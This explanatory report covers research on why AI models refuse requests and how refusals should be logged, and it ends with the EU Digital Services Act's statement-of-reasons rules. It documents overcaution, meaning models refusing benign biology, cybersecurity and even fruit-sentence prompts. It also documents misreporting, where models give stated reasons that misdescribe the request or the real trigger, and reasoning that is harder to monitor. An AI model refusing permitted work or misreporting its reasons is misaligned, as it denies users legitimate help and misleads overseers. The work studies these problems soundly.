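Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran repeated tests of this kind on eight small open models. They added one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of prompts that the models had previously answered. The refusal rate rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2.

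The synonym test casts doubt on many stated reasons. If a model says it declined a request because the request "could cause harm", replacing a word with a synonym should make no difference, since the request is just as harmful. If the model refuses less often after the change, the original wording was part of the cause, and the reply is unlikely to mention it.

Stray words can make the stated reason misleading in a different way. When Zhang and colleagues added the words with the strongest effect to harmless prompts, 98.6% of the resulting refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. Such refusals name the real trigger but misdescribe the request, so a log that copied them would record a request the user never made.

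Safety training offers one explanation. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models learn to associate refusal with harmless parts of harmful training examples, including ordinary phrases that ask for help. Refusal rates fell as the researchers reworded those phrases to look less like the training examples.

### A test with controls

A model sometimes says it is declining because something is missing, such as proof that the biologist's laboratory is authorized. Rastogi (2026) tested such reasons in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, though not for refusals. Six open models used short profiles to choose between possible answers to quiz questions (the "candidates"), then explained what was missing from an option they had rejected. Rastogi added a sentence containing the missing fact and asked again.

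In one example, the stated reason passed the test. A Llama model had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It explained that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence in the same place did not change the choice, and neither did adding either sentence to the profile of a film the model had not mentioned.

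Results across many questions were mixed. When three of the models had four options per question, adding the missing fact changed their choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. In cases where only one of the two edits made the model pick the rejected option, that edit was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The effect was not statistically significant for the other three models, or for the original three when they had six options.

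In the control, which produced the strongest result, the same irrelevant sentence moved the model's choice more when Rastogi added it to the option the model had rejected than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. Drawing attention to the rejected option had an effect whatever the sentence contained. An investigator who supplied the missing fact without this control could mistake that effect for proof that the stated reason was true.

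Rastogi also found an easier check, which is to compare the stated reason with the input. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific fact, the profile already contained the fact that the model described as missing. Similarly, when a refusal mentions a weapon, an auditor could check whether the user's message mentions one before running any tests.

Training may make explanations more accurate. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model requests along with a description of the user's role, and recorded whether removing the description switched the model between refusing and answering. They then trained the model to predict the result. This training slightly changed the model's behavior, but the training examples still described the old behavior. Where the two differed, the model's explanations matched the new behavior 63% of the time for refusals.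 The figures were 79% and 82% on two other tasks, which tested whether the model gave in to hints or flattered the user.

A provider could use this method to have a model report its own triggers, and could publish the measured error rate alongside the reports. The error rate for refusals currently looks too high for anyone to rely on a single entry. The method also tests only whether removing one given feature would change the outcome, so it would not find a trigger that nobody had thought to ask about.

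### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer, and a provider could keep that text as a record of why the model refused. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the text affects the decision in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five pieces of reasoning, and then five answers from each piece. Answers that shared the same reasoning varied much less than answers that did not, whereas they would have varied equally if the model had decided whether to refuse before it began to reason. For GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

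The reasoning therefore influences the refusal, but it can do so through wording that looks unimportant. One prompt asked how to commit identity theft. When the reasoning of a small DeepSeek model opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model gave no help in any of 15 runs. When it opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model complied almost fully. Neither opening contains an argument for or against helping. An auditor reading the whole text would probably look for the argument that decided the outcome and overlook the first sentence.

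This result comes from prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues chose because the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. Its developer trained it specifically to reason about safety policies, while the DeepSeek model's developer documented no such training. The written reasoning may be a better guide in models with that training, though the two models also differed in size.

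Newer models may leave less reasoning to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Blind Refusal* raises the possibility that a model's discussion of a request has little to do with its decision. Pattison and colleagues created 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help evading a rule. Except in a control group, the rule was clearly indefensible in that situation because the body that imposed it had no authority, the rule itself was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The researchers sent the cases to 18 model configurations and counted a reply as a refusal if it offered sympathy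 or alternatives but not the help requested.

The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade indefensible rules. In 57.5% of these cases, and in more than half of the refusals, the AI judge found that the reply had considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about whether a rule is legitimate but that this reasoning does not control whether they refuse.

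The refusal rate is better established than that explanation. The human reviewers found that the judge gave models too much credit for considering the user's grounds, so 57.5% is probably too high. Some models may also have refused because of a separate danger, such as a physical risk or legal trouble for the user. In cases that required no independently dangerous knowledge, the refusal rate was lower but still 59.6%.

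The models also responded somewhat to the quality of the rule, helping in 24.6% of cases with an indefensible rule and 4.2% of control cases. But the two groups contained different stories, so this is not a strict counterfactual test. A stricter test would keep the same user, rule and request, and change only the fact that makes the rule unfair.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Zhang and colleagues compared activations just before the answer for prompts ending in a harm-related word and prompts ending in a neutral one. Different harmful words shifted the activations in much the same direction. When the researchers shifted the activations in that direction themselves, without changing the prompt, refusals rose by 4 to 39 points, depending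 on the model. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect.

This is stronger evidence than a written explanation because the researchers altered part of the mechanism and the behavior changed. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found separate internal features for harm and for refusal in two small open models, and showed that the harm features act on the refusal features. A false positive could therefore arise because the model wrongly detected harm, or because it refused despite detecting little. These faults might need different repairs even though they could produce the same reply.

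However, a direction shared by many kinds of harmful word cannot show which rule the model was applying. "Bomb" and "illegal" push the activations the same way, although a company might cover them in different policies. The method also works less well in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a similar direction, the models complied with more harmful requests, but less reliably than older models had. Their scores on harmless reasoning tests also typically fell by 5% to 30%, so the direction evidently affects more than refusal.

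Researchers also have to decide what an internal feature means. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a preliminary weekend project, used statistics to select features that seemed to mark refusal in a small Gemma model, but did not confirm what they meant. The features were active for 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts that the model answered, so they may have been detecting biology. An auditor who trusted the label would have seen signs of refusal in ordinary answers.

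The same project's results suggest that refusals labeled "biosecurity" can stem from a different concern. One Gemma model refused 25% to 50% of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal under US federal law but are not a biological weapon, and none of the prompts closer to real biological hazards. A Llama model did the opposite, so the pattern does not hold across models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, for describing activations in ordinary language. One model turns an activation into text, and another reconstructs the activation from that text. A poor reconstruction shows that the text left something out, but some of its sentences can be false even when the reconstruction is good. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But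 Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer researchers read. It recommends validating a repeated theme independently before treating it as an audit finding.

Lindsey describes growing use of interpretability to investigate the causes of serious incidents at Anthropic. These investigations can combine evidence from inside the model with logs and repeated tests. Investigating every refusal this way would take far more work, and outside researchers can't use this method at all when a company keeps a model's weights private.

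### When two components would each refuse

Even a perfect account of why one component refused a request can give the wrong impression if another component would have refused it anyway. Suppose someone asks Fable 5 for laboratory methods that would make a virus more dangerous. The input classifier blocks the request, and the log records "classifier, biological harm". The main model never writes an answer, but its safety training would have led it to decline too.

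The model would still refuse if Anthropic switched off the classifier, and the classifier would still trigger a refusal if Anthropic instead removed the model's safety training. A simple counterfactual test therefore suggests that neither caused the refusal, because removing either one alone leaves the outcome unchanged. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that each cause was sufficient without the other.

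A log with a single "cause" field avoids the puzzle by recording whichever component acted first. As a result, two quite different situations produce the same entry:

| Would the input classifier block it? | Would the model decline it? | Single "cause" entry | Result if the classifier let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Classifier | The user gets an answer |
| Yes | Yes | Classifier | The model declines |
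| No | Yes | Model | No change, because the classifier already let it through |

The difference matters for anyone estimating the classifier's effect. If the classifier blocks 1,000 requests in a month and the model would have declined 900 of them, the classifier alone kept only 100 users from getting an answer. A company that retrained it after complaints might expect to restore 1,000 answers but restore only 100. A researcher comparing entries by component would also wrongly conclude that the model rarely refuses such requests, since the classifier blocks most of them before they reach the model.

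Companies often want this overlap. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview's own refusals were real but too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary, and argued that public versions of such models need additional safeguards. When a model has both its own refusals and a classifier, either one alone would block some requests, and only the classifier would block others. The model's decisions vary between runs, so the same request can move between these groups.

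To find out how often the model would also have declined requests that the classifier blocked, a provider could privately rerun a sample of them with the classifier off. It would need to run each request several times and record how often the model declined, such as in eight of ten runs. Some runs might produce dangerous answers, so the provider would have to restrict access to the results or delete the text after labelling it.

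Records from ordinary operation already provide some evidence of whether the recorded reason is the real one. If a classifier stops a reply partway through, the model had been helping up to that point. If the model writes a refusal, the input classifier must have let the request through. This evidence is incomplete, because in the first case the model might have declined later in the reply, and in the second an output classifier might have blocked an answer if the model had written one.

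Reasons for refusal can also overlap within the model. If the laboratory software company tells its assistant to discuss only the company's software, a dangerous virology request breaks both that instruction and Anthropic's safety rules. The model writes a single refusal, so there are no separate events to record, and the refusal might mention either rule or neither. An investigator could remove the company's instruction and repeat the request to see whether the model still refuses.

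### What to log as fact and what to mark as inference

A log can include all of this material if it labels the status of each item correctly. The model's explanation is the easiest item to mislabel. The provider can store the exact text and record as fact that the model wrote it, but the claim that the text describes the cause of the refusal is an inference and needs its own evidence.

| Item | Status | What should accompany it |
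|---|---|---|
| A component blocked the request or passed it to another model | Fact | The component's version and its place in the sequence |
| A classifier's score passed the threshold | Fact | Both numbers |
| The model gave a reason in its reply or reasoning | Fact about the text only | The exact wording, marked as a quotation |
| The reply was a refusal | Assigned label | Who or what assigned it, and the measured error rate |
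| The component was serving a particular rule | Assigned label | Who assigned it, and the rule's version |
| Something in the request triggered the refusal | Inference | The edits, the controls and the number of runs |
| Another component would also have refused | Inference | The result of runs without the first component |
| An internal feature contributed to the refusal | Inference | The method, the model version and any independent validation |

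Providers will test only a small share of refusals in this way. For the rest, they should log the deeper cause as "not tested" rather than enter the model's own explanation.

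## What outside researchers can find out without the provider's logs

Researchers outside an AI company can send requests as any customer would and study the replies, but they can't read the company's logs or rerun a request with a classifier switched off. They can learn little from one refusal, but thousands of refusals of carefully chosen prompts can show whether a service treats similar requests alike, and sometimes which component blocked a request.

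### Testing with matched prompts

A matched test changes one feature of a request and keeps the rest the same. *RefusalBench* contains 47 sets of three prompts on protein design. In one set, the first prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein. The other two change the target to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin under special US controls. *RefusalBench* labels the three tiers benign, borderline and dual-use. If a model answers the first prompt and refuses the third, the change of target probably caused the refusal.

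The prompts in this set also name different software and phrase the task differently, so the match isn't exact. Synonym tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that small changes in wording can affect refusals. Using many sets reduces this problem because an odd phrase in one has little effect on the average.

The researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models and collected 13,389 labelled responses. For most models, three AI judges labelled each response and the majority decided. The labels covered how far the model complied and what reason it gave.

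Some of the categories for those reasons came from an earlier paper, *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which divided refusals into 16 categories and separated requests that a model cannot fulfil from those it should not. One annotator labelled more than 8,600 examples from public training data, and four people independently labelled another 500. The team then trained classifiers to sort the refusals of models whose workings are private, though such labels describe only the text of a reply.

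### Filters and models in BioSecBench-Refusal

In biology, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) have separated refusals by providers' filters from refusals by models. Their paper, *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested AI agents on 107 tasks written by 14 experts. The 61 routine tasks come from published research. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional and contain a hidden hazard, usually in an attached file. One is a question about how to produce and purify a protein. The prompt doesn't mention that the protein is toxic, so the agent has to examine the sequence to find out.

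The team tested 16 configurations, each combining a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with software that lets it use files and tools. Each configuration attempted every task three times. Of the 5,136 runs, 4,627 produced a result the team could score. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Claude Opus models had the highest rates on both.

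Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team ones. This is partly because the routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards react mainly to surface wording. They also cite a correlation of 0.91 between the configurations' refusal rates on routine and red-team tasks. That is weaker evidence, since a generally cautious system would refuse more of both whatever it was reacting to.

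Some systems recognise hidden hazards. *ABC-Bench* (2026) included a task on evading the safety checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The prompt concealed this purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused the task every time. Only GPT-5.4 ever refused another task, which was about programming a laboratory robot.

Wintermute and colleagues identified filter refusals by searching for the stop reason `refusal`, which Anthropic returns, and for the stock phrases that OpenAI and xAI use. An AI judge then read the remaining runs to find refusals written by the model. When GPT-5.5 received the routine tasks as ordinary requests, OpenAI's filter stopped 40% of them and the model itself declined 4%.

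Forty of the 44 percentage points depend on the filter, so training a less cautious model could remove at most 4. A regulator who saw only the 44% total might tell OpenAI to do that training. Given this split, the regulator should instead ask which rule the filter enforces, where OpenAI set its threshold, and whether verified biologists can get an exemption.

Loosening the filter might not restore all the blocked answers, because the model might have declined some of those tasks itself. Without the filter, the refusal rate could be anywhere from 4% to 44%, and only OpenAI can narrow that range.

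In a second version of the test, the researchers told the agents that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them to judge whether to accept it. In one GPT-5.5 configuration, the filter again stopped 40% of routine tasks, and the model rejected another 20%. This suggests that the model refuses many more tasks when told to look for risks.

This version improved detection of real hazards only slightly. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks, up from 13%. Few runs got past the filters, so few could be judged. A regulator who only told companies to remove their filters would be relying on models that miss most of these hidden hazards.

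### Why refusing more is not the same as being safer

In *RefusalBench*, strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Strict refusals include replies that decline or deflect the request, but not partial answers with warnings.

The researchers compared Anthropic's four models with the rest, adjusting for task type and risk level. The odds of a refusal, meaning refusals divided by non-refusals, were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. With only four of them, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78. On benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the time and the others 12.9%.

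*RefusalBench* argues that this gap comes from Anthropic's whole access path, including its filters. As evidence, it notes that 99.8% of the company's 2,223 strict refusals had the same reason code, `safety_policy`, as if a filter were returning a few standard replies. But the study automatically gave that code to any response that a provider's filter had blocked, so the uniformity is partly a result of the study's own procedure.

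A smaller experiment supports their argument better. The researchers tried four alternative settings for the system prompt, the background instructions a model receives, on five models. One setting described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, and another told the model to refuse when in doubt. The two Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four settings. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce this result, although a model trained very firmly to refuse such prompts could too.

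To judge whether a system refuses the right requests, the researchers used Youden's J, which is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. Suppose someone sends two models 100 dangerous and 100 harmless prompts:

- Model A refuses 80 dangerous prompts and 5 harmless ones, so J = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.
- Model B refuses 95 dangerous prompts and 90 harmless ones, so J = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

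Model B refuses more than twice as many prompts, but it barely distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. A perfect score is 1. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a negative score means that the model refuses harmless requests more often than dangerous ones.

Several real models resemble Model B. The figures below come from *RefusalBench*, which treats dual-use prompts as the dangerous ones when calculating J.

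| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.671 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most but had one of the lowest scores, while Grok 4.20 had the highest score and ranked seventh by refusal rate. Anthropic's refusal rate rose by 16 points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so there was no improvement on those, and nearly all the additional refusals were of benign or borderline work.

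If a developer has released its filter, researchers can calculate J for the filter on its own. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of threats and refused 55% of legitimate research, so its J is 0.21. A Nemotron classifier caught 9% and refused 12%, so its J is slightly below zero. Outsiders can't run this test on OpenAI's or Anthropic's private filters.

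The score depends heavily on which prompts count as dangerous. A protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could be a treatment, yet *RefusalBench* gives a model credit for refusing to design one. The test by Wintermute and colleagues treats designing a protein that binds to cobra toxin as routine work and penalizes refusal. The two benchmarks would therefore score the same cautious policy in opposite ways.

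*RefusalBench* also includes 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose. When the researchers used these as the dangerous group, the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.13 to 0.92. The project's paper uses the dual-use version in its main analysis, but the leaderboard uses the explicit version and labels it the paper's headline metric. A quoted score is therefore ambiguous unless the version is given.

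J also does not depend on how common dangerous requests are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and a service refuses at Grok's rates. It would refuse about 82 dangerous requests and about 3,000 harmless ones, so over 97% of its refusals would be of harmless requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage the 82 could have done. A regulator should ask for both refusal rates, since J combines them and gives them equal weight.

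### Refusals in a test about fruit

Researchers sometimes come across wrongful refusals while studying something else. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect the hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, that Anthropic adds to Claude's text. In the main test, Claude Fable 5.1 received a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits. The model had to write the number without spaces in a sentence such as "I ate [number]" and finish the sentence with one of four fruits.

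Fable refused 3,875 of 8,840 requests, or 44%. These refusals contained no text, only the stop reason `refusal` and the category `cyber`. From these labels, an outsider can see that Anthropic's safeguards classified a question about fruit as a cybersecurity risk. The empty replies might otherwise have looked like a technical fault.

The code also made it possible to test variations of the prompt. When Desyatirikov wrote the same number without spaces, Fable refused none of 2,304 requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never refused at all. In a related test, Fable refused all eight prompts that asked for "the digit 7 written twelve times in a row" but none of the 936 that asked for "the number made of twelve copies of the digit 7".

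These comparisons suggest that the classifier was reacting to the form of the prompt rather than to the answer, though Desyatirikov regards this as unproven. The code doesn't identify what triggered a refusal. In a pilot, Fable refused every prompt that began "I harvested". Security specialists talk about "harvesting" passwords, which might explain these refusals, but only Anthropic could check.

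The refusals also made the experiment's official result inconclusive. Desyatirikov had decided in advance that the result would count only if refusals did not cluster on particular numbers, but the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. The main statistic still suggested a watermark, so a researcher who dropped the empty replies without saying so might have reported a clear finding.

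### Comparing groups and stated purposes

Matched prompts can also show whether a system protects some groups better than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) took 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text and inserted each of 41 groups as the target, producing 32,800 prompts. An ideal safeguard would refuse them all, so a lower refusal rate for one group means weaker protection for that group.

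In tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now old models, all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were consistently among the nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the lowest. Gemini and Llama also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

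Khorramrouz and Levy ran the prompts on Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off, and again with them set to block only content that was very likely to be harmful. Refusal rates were high for Ethiopians, Turks and Indians in both settings, so the adjustable filters probably did not cause that pattern.

An auditor reading a refusal log could miss these differences even if every entry were correct. Each entry might read "main model, hateful content", and the disparity would appear only when the auditor compared the groups.

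Common methods of measuring bias miss differences in how often a model refuses prompts about different groups. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about people with various nationalities and mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Auditors often discard refusals before they score a model for bias. Even when Kashif and colleagues included them, none of seven scoring tools detected the difference, because each tool scores one reply at a time.

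The user's stated purpose can also change the outcome. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, from the AI security company Irregular, describes two prompts that both ask a model to find secret credentials in a computer system and delete its audit logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other because of the purpose the user gave. Claiming a good purpose doesn't always help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* used 2,390 real examples from a US student cyber defence competition and found that models refused more often when users said they had authorization.

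Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose ignoring the stated purpose and rating the technical content of a request as low, moderate or high on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm the answer could cause if the user were an attacker
- how much expertise the answer would provide
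- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A company can turn these ratings into a rule, such as a strict one that allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit to defenders. Experts judged the request for credentials to have moderate risk and limited benefit, so this rule would refuse both versions.

An outside auditor could have experts rate a set of prompts before testing, apply the company's rule to the ratings, and list every model decision that departs from it. This would test whether the company follows its own policy, which a refusal rate can't do. But the company would have to publish a rule precise enough to apply this way, and the ratings would still depend on expert judgment. Irregular acknowledges that rating prompts one at a time may miss an attacker who splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces.

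### Limits of outside tests

None of these tests measures false positives as a provider would define them, because outsiders don't have the provider's detailed rules. Wintermute and colleagues stress that their routine tasks are comparable to work scientific journals already publish, not "perfectly safe". The choice of tasks can also reflect the researchers' interests. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, who helped lead the project, describes using AI for bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration".

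Most of the prompts are also invented. Researchers choose them to reveal differences, so a 40% refusal rate on a benchmark doesn't mean that 40% of biologists' requests are refused. Real requests are harder to obtain. The competition examples in *Defensive Refusal Bias* are closer to actual work, although students defending a network in a contest aren't representative of a provider's customers. Models refused examples containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language.

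Labelling errors can change a conclusion. Kashif and colleagues searched for refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't". Their first search matched only straight apostrophes, so it missed 20 refusals about North Koreans that used curly ones. The mistake cut the measured ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15 in one dataset.

AI judges make mistakes too. In the *RefusalBench* experiment with system prompts, one judge labelled 58% of the responses it read as having no real content, while the other two gave that label to 17% and 10%. The researchers found that many of those responses were long technical answers, and excluded the label from their count of refusals.

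Partial answers are a different problem because researchers can reasonably disagree about whether they count as refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro strictly refused 17% of dual-use prompts and gave partial help on another 64%. Counting partial help as refusal raises its refusal rate to 81%, which makes the model look very cautious rather than permissive.

Results can go out of date without any change in a model's name. LatchBio retested Grok 4.6 after its release and found that the version then in service performed much better on the refusal benchmark than versions tested earlier. Similarly, Desyatirikov found no sign of a watermark in Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026 but did in November, under the same identifier. Anthropic had updated its support page by then, but the page did not say when the change took effect. An outsider who measures a rise in refusals often can't tell whether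 the provider changed the model, the filter or the threshold.

Researchers can also lose their access by testing. Someone who sends hundreds of prompts about toxins looks much like an attacker, and OpenAI can suspend accounts or permanently block user identifiers over suspicious requests. A suspension would also distort the data, because later refusals would reflect the account's history and not the prompts. Researchers can reduce the risk by arranging the test with the provider first, but the provider then knows which account is running the test and could treat it differently.

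Other researchers may be unable to repeat the most sensitive tests. Wintermute and colleagues have published only two of their 107 tasks, because the rest could help someone do harm. *RefusalBench* withholds its 15 most dangerous prompts but publishes a digital fingerprint of each one, so that anyone who later obtains a prompt through approved channels can confirm that it is the original.

Outside tests reveal least about the people whom these systems wrongly refuse. A test account has no history, and the researcher chooses the prompts, whereas a real biologist may have a verified account, a long conversation behind her, and an employer whose software adds its own instructions. Outside tests can show that a filter often blocks work like hers, but not how many biologists it blocked last month, whether it affected some countries or professions more than others, or how many of the people it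 blocked gave up.

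## How the EU makes platforms state reasons for moderation decisions

An AI company can refuse a request without telling outsiders why, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a social network that removes a post to explain the decision to the person who posted it and send a copy of the explanation to a public database. These duties have applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024, so researchers can now study what companies write when a law makes them give reasons for millions of decisions a day.

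### What a statement of reasons must contain

Suppose the biologist posts her virus genome on a social network and the network takes it down. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) entitles her to a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The duty covers every service that stores information for its users, from web hosts to social networks. It applies when a service considers content illegal or contrary to its terms and therefore removes, blocks or demotes it, restricts payments, suspends or ends its service, or suspends or closes an account.

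In its statement of reasons, a platform has to identify the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts. If the platform hides one post in Germany for 30 days and deletes another across the EU, the two authors should receive different statements.

The network must also give the facts and circumstances it relied on, including whether it acted on someone's report of illegal content or on its own initiative. It names the person who made the report only where strictly necessary.

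In a separate item, the network must disclose whether software detected the post and whether it used software in making the decision. It does not have to identify the software, so a list of banned words and a large AI model could produce the same entry.

The network must state the ground for its decision by citing a rule and explaining why the post breaks it. The rule is a law if the network considers the genome illegal, or a clause of the network's own terms if the post breaks those. Without the explanation, the biologist would know which rule the network applied but not what was wrong with her post.

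The statement must also explain how the user can challenge the decision. An online platform has to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so software cannot settle a complaint alone. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This body charges the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body's decision does not bind either side, and the user can still go to court.

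According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. This suggests that a usable explanation and a route of appeal can correct many errors. It does not mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to pursue them.

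This information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" in the circumstances, and it must be good enough for the user to challenge the decision.

Under Article 17, a service does not have to state its reasons in three cases: it has no electronic contact details for the user, it is carrying out an authority's order to act against illegal content, or the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is mostly spam. The article does not explain the spam exemption, but a spammer with thousands of accounts could use the explanations to adjust the next batch of spam. There is no wider exemption for other explanations that might help someone get around a rule.

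### The public database

Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send their decisions and statements, "without undue delay" and without personal data, to a database run by the European Commission. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads its users' information to the public, such as a social network, marketplace or app store. Web hosts are not online platforms, so they must give their users statements but do not have to report to the database. Micro and small companies are also exempt from reporting unless their platform is "very large", meaning it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

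In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 active platforms, which marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. In the database's first 100 days, which began in September 2023, 16 platforms sent about 15 million a day.

Most of these records have little to do with speech. Google Shopping submitted two thirds of the statements in the first 100 days. A monthly tally, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that Google Shopping still removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Figures for the whole database therefore mainly reflect how a few marketplaces treat product listings.

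The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the fixed fields of the form that platforms submit for each statement of reasons. Every statement must include at least one type of restriction, the countries covered, the type and date of the content, a category of violation, the source of the case, two entries on automation and an identifier. The platform must also select either illegal content or content incompatible with its terms as the ground for its decision.

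Three entries are free text: up to 5,000 characters for the facts the platform relied on, 500 for the legal or contractual ground, and 2,000 for an explanation of how that ground applies. A link to the rule, the language of the content, and keywords that narrow down the category are optional.

The form omits the moderated content and information about redress, both of which an auditor would want. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) identified the missing redress information as the notable gap between the form and Article 17. The European Commission responds in its *General FAQ* that redress concerns only the person who receives the statement. Without the content, researchers can check whether a platform's records are consistent with each other, but they cannot judge whether a decision was right.

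The records are also public for only a limited time. Users can search them for 180 days and download daily files for 18 months. The Commission then moves the files to internal storage and publishes only totals. Under that policy, it should have removed the files for the first 100 days from the download page by mid-2025, so a new researcher who wanted to repeat the earliest studies would need someone else's copy.

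### What platforms wrote at first

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements of reasons from ten days in November 2023, when only very large platforms had to report. The platforms attributed 99.8% of the decisions to their own terms and 0.2% to the law. The share of content that was illegal may have been higher than 0.2%, because a platform whose terms forbid hate speech can remove an illegal post without deciding whether it is illegal. The database is therefore a poor measure of how much illegal content is online, although tracking such content was one of its purposes.

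The free-text fields were worse. TikTok explained the facts of 98.5% of its decisions with the same sentence, which said that it had acted on its own initiative, although the form already has a separate field for that. Google Shopping used the same paragraph in 99.5% of its statements. The paragraph listed everything the company might consider in any case, such as product data, website quality and past violations, so a seller couldn't tell which of them had counted. Instagram's standard text was 51 characters long in a field that allows 5,000.

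Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms of service as the ground for every removal under those terms. It cited the same section for content it had marked as illegal, where platforms are supposed to cite a law on the form. Platforms left the optional link to the relevant rule empty 99.9% of the time.

AliExpress did better, writing specific explanations for 173,292 statements about illegal content in those ten days. It told one seller that the brand name on a product was wrong, and another that a product looked too much like a different company's logo. Most of the explanations were in Chinese, which limits their use to a European regulator, but they show that a company can give specific reasons in large numbers. Product listings may be easier to explain than hateful posts, since a wrong brand name is a simple fact.

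Kaushal and colleagues considered it an open question whether the templates' general wording is "clear and specific", and they did not conclude that the templates broke the law. The copies in the database lack personal data, so some users may have received more detail than researchers can see.

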